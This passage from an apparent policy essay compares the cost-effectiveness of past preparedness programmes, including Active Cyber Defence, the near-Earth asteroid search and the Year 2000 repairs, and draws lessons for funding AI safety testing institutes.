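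The published results do not include the cost of the service. The strategy that launched the programme had a budget of £1.9bn over five years, but it covered far more than removing websites. *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026), by Netcraft, the contractor that does the removals, claims 1.2m removals in the past year, with more than half of phishing addresses taken down within an hour. If the service cost £10m a year, each removal would have to prevent an average of £8.33 of harm to break even. That threshold is low, although criminals can set up another site in minutes, which reduces the benefit of each removal.

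Active Cyber Defence is the closest of these cases to AI testing. Both deal with adaptive attackers, find specific weaknesses, ask a private company to act, and can measure how quickly it does so. The main difference is that the programme deals with crimes in progress, such as fake tax websites, so nobody has to guess whether criminals would have thought of them.

### The search for large asteroids

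The spending on asteroid defence that Chevalier compared with Jones's figures was mainly for learning how to push an asteroid off course. An earlier NASA programme only looked for asteroids. In 1998 it set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that target a couple of years late. The search cost NASA around $4m a year for much of that time, or perhaps $50m in total, not counting telescopes that others had already paid for. Astronomers have now found about 95% of these asteroids, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

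Chevalier gives the yearly chance of an impact that might end civilisation as about 1 in 700,000. If astronomers have ruled out 95% of the objects that could cause one in the coming century, the chance for that period falls to about 1 in 14 million a year. It falls because the search showed that these objects were never going to hit Earth in that time. Knowing this, governments can decide not to build defences against them.

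The search therefore returned nothing in avoided harm. It is fairer to judge it by its expected value before anyone knew the result. Suppose an impact would have killed a tenth of Americans, whose lives the government values at $7m each. The expected loss was then about $340m a year, or $4.9bn in present value over a century at a 7% discount rate. If the search gave the country even a 10% chance of preventing an impact, it was worth nearly ten times its cost.

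The search for smaller asteroids has received less consistent support. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but Chevalier notes that it provided little money at first. When the deadline passed, astronomers had found only about 40%.

The asteroid case supports paying to reduce uncertainty, even when the likely finding is that there is no threat. It is less useful for judging how long such a finding will remain valid. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead and estimate how many asteroids they have yet to find. A test of an AI model applies to that model, and a more capable one may be released before the evaluators finish their report.

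### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100bn on fixing the problem. The federal government's share was about $8.5bn. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued since about whether the repairs prevented failures or were unnecessary.

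The quiet New Year in 2000 doesn't settle whether the Y2K problem was serious. Suppose an official in 1999 thought there was a 50% chance that it was serious and was certain that the repairs would work. She would have expected a quiet New Year either way, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If she thought the repairs had an 80% chance of working, her estimate should fall only to 44%.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most Y2K spending was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious failures. This evidence is good but not conclusive. Countries that started late relied less on computers and could use software that American suppliers had already repaired, so some American spending that looks wasted may have protected countries such as Italy. Public knowledge about AI safety could have a similar effect. A country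 that spent nothing could benefit from what others learned, and its lack of problems could be mistaken for evidence that the spending was unnecessary.

Individual repairs were much easier to judge. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, so they knew many of the faults were real. A few faults got through, including one that led a hospital laboratory in Sheffield to miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome.

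Repairing a program in advance was worthwhile only if the repair cost less than the expected loss from failure. If a program had a 30% chance of failing and a failure would cost £20,000, including the repair, the expected loss was £6,000. Spending £10,000 to prevent it was a waste, even though the fault was real. The same repair was worthwhile if the failure would have cost a hospital £1m. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited for programs to fail and then fixed them. AI testers could sort flaws in a similar way and concentrate on those that could cause irreversible damage.

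### Features that went with good returns

| Programme | Known threat | Specific measure | Measurable output | Fixed end | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra US homeland security | Partly | No | No | No | Poor, unless it stopped very large attacks |
| Cockpit doors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good, if the assumed effect is right |
| Air marshals | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Poor, if the assumed effect is right |
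| US reserve vaccine sites | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Poor |
| Active Cyber Defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Search for large asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Year 2000 repairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

A known threat and a specific measure against it helped, but they did not guarantee a good return, as the air marshal programme showed. A measurable output made it easier to see whether a programme was working, but it did not ensure that anyone acted on the results. Officials knew in 2018 that the reserve vaccine sites were almost empty, and the sites were still not ready two years later.

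Whether a project had a fixed end seems to have mattered more. Airlines fitted the doors and astronomers completed most of their search before political attention could fade, while the vaccine sites needed new money every year to be of any use. AI testing has no fixed end either, so it has the same weakness. A government could reduce it by giving the institute shorter tasks that have a clear end, such as checking every AI system used in the electricity grid by a certain date.

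The Year 2000 repairs had all four features and still may have been a poor investment. They differ from the doors and the asteroid search mainly in price. A measure that costs $40m a year or $50m in total needs to prevent very little harm to be worthwhile, and the country loses little if the threat turns out to be imaginary. Because the repairs cost $100bn, it matters a great deal whether most of them were necessary.

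In the scale of their spending, AI security institutions look more like the asteroid search than like homeland security. AISI's budget of about $88m a year is less than 1/800 of the $75bn that Mueller and Stewart examined. It therefore puts much less money at risk, although nobody has measured how much harm AISI prevents.

### Programmes that leave no record

These cases are not a random sample of preparedness spending. The NCSC and its contractor published most of the figures on Active Cyber Defence, and both want to show success. GAO tends to investigate programmes that have run into trouble. Intelligence agencies may keep their best results secret, and small programmes that achieve nothing often close without anyone studying them.

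Selective publication can greatly distort the apparent share of programmes that are good value. Suppose 30 programmes out of 100 are good value, and researchers publish evaluations of 60% of the good ones but only 10% of the others. The published record will then contain 18 successes and seven failures, a success rate of 72% when the true rate is 30%. If auditors concentrate on failures instead, the record will understate the true rate.

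Tracking every item in a single budget would give a fairer sample. Britain's AI security package of October 2026 has ten items, including a biosecurity laboratory and a chip design academy. If the Treasury chose a measure of success for each one now and published all ten results in 2031, the record would also include any failures that had drawn little attention.
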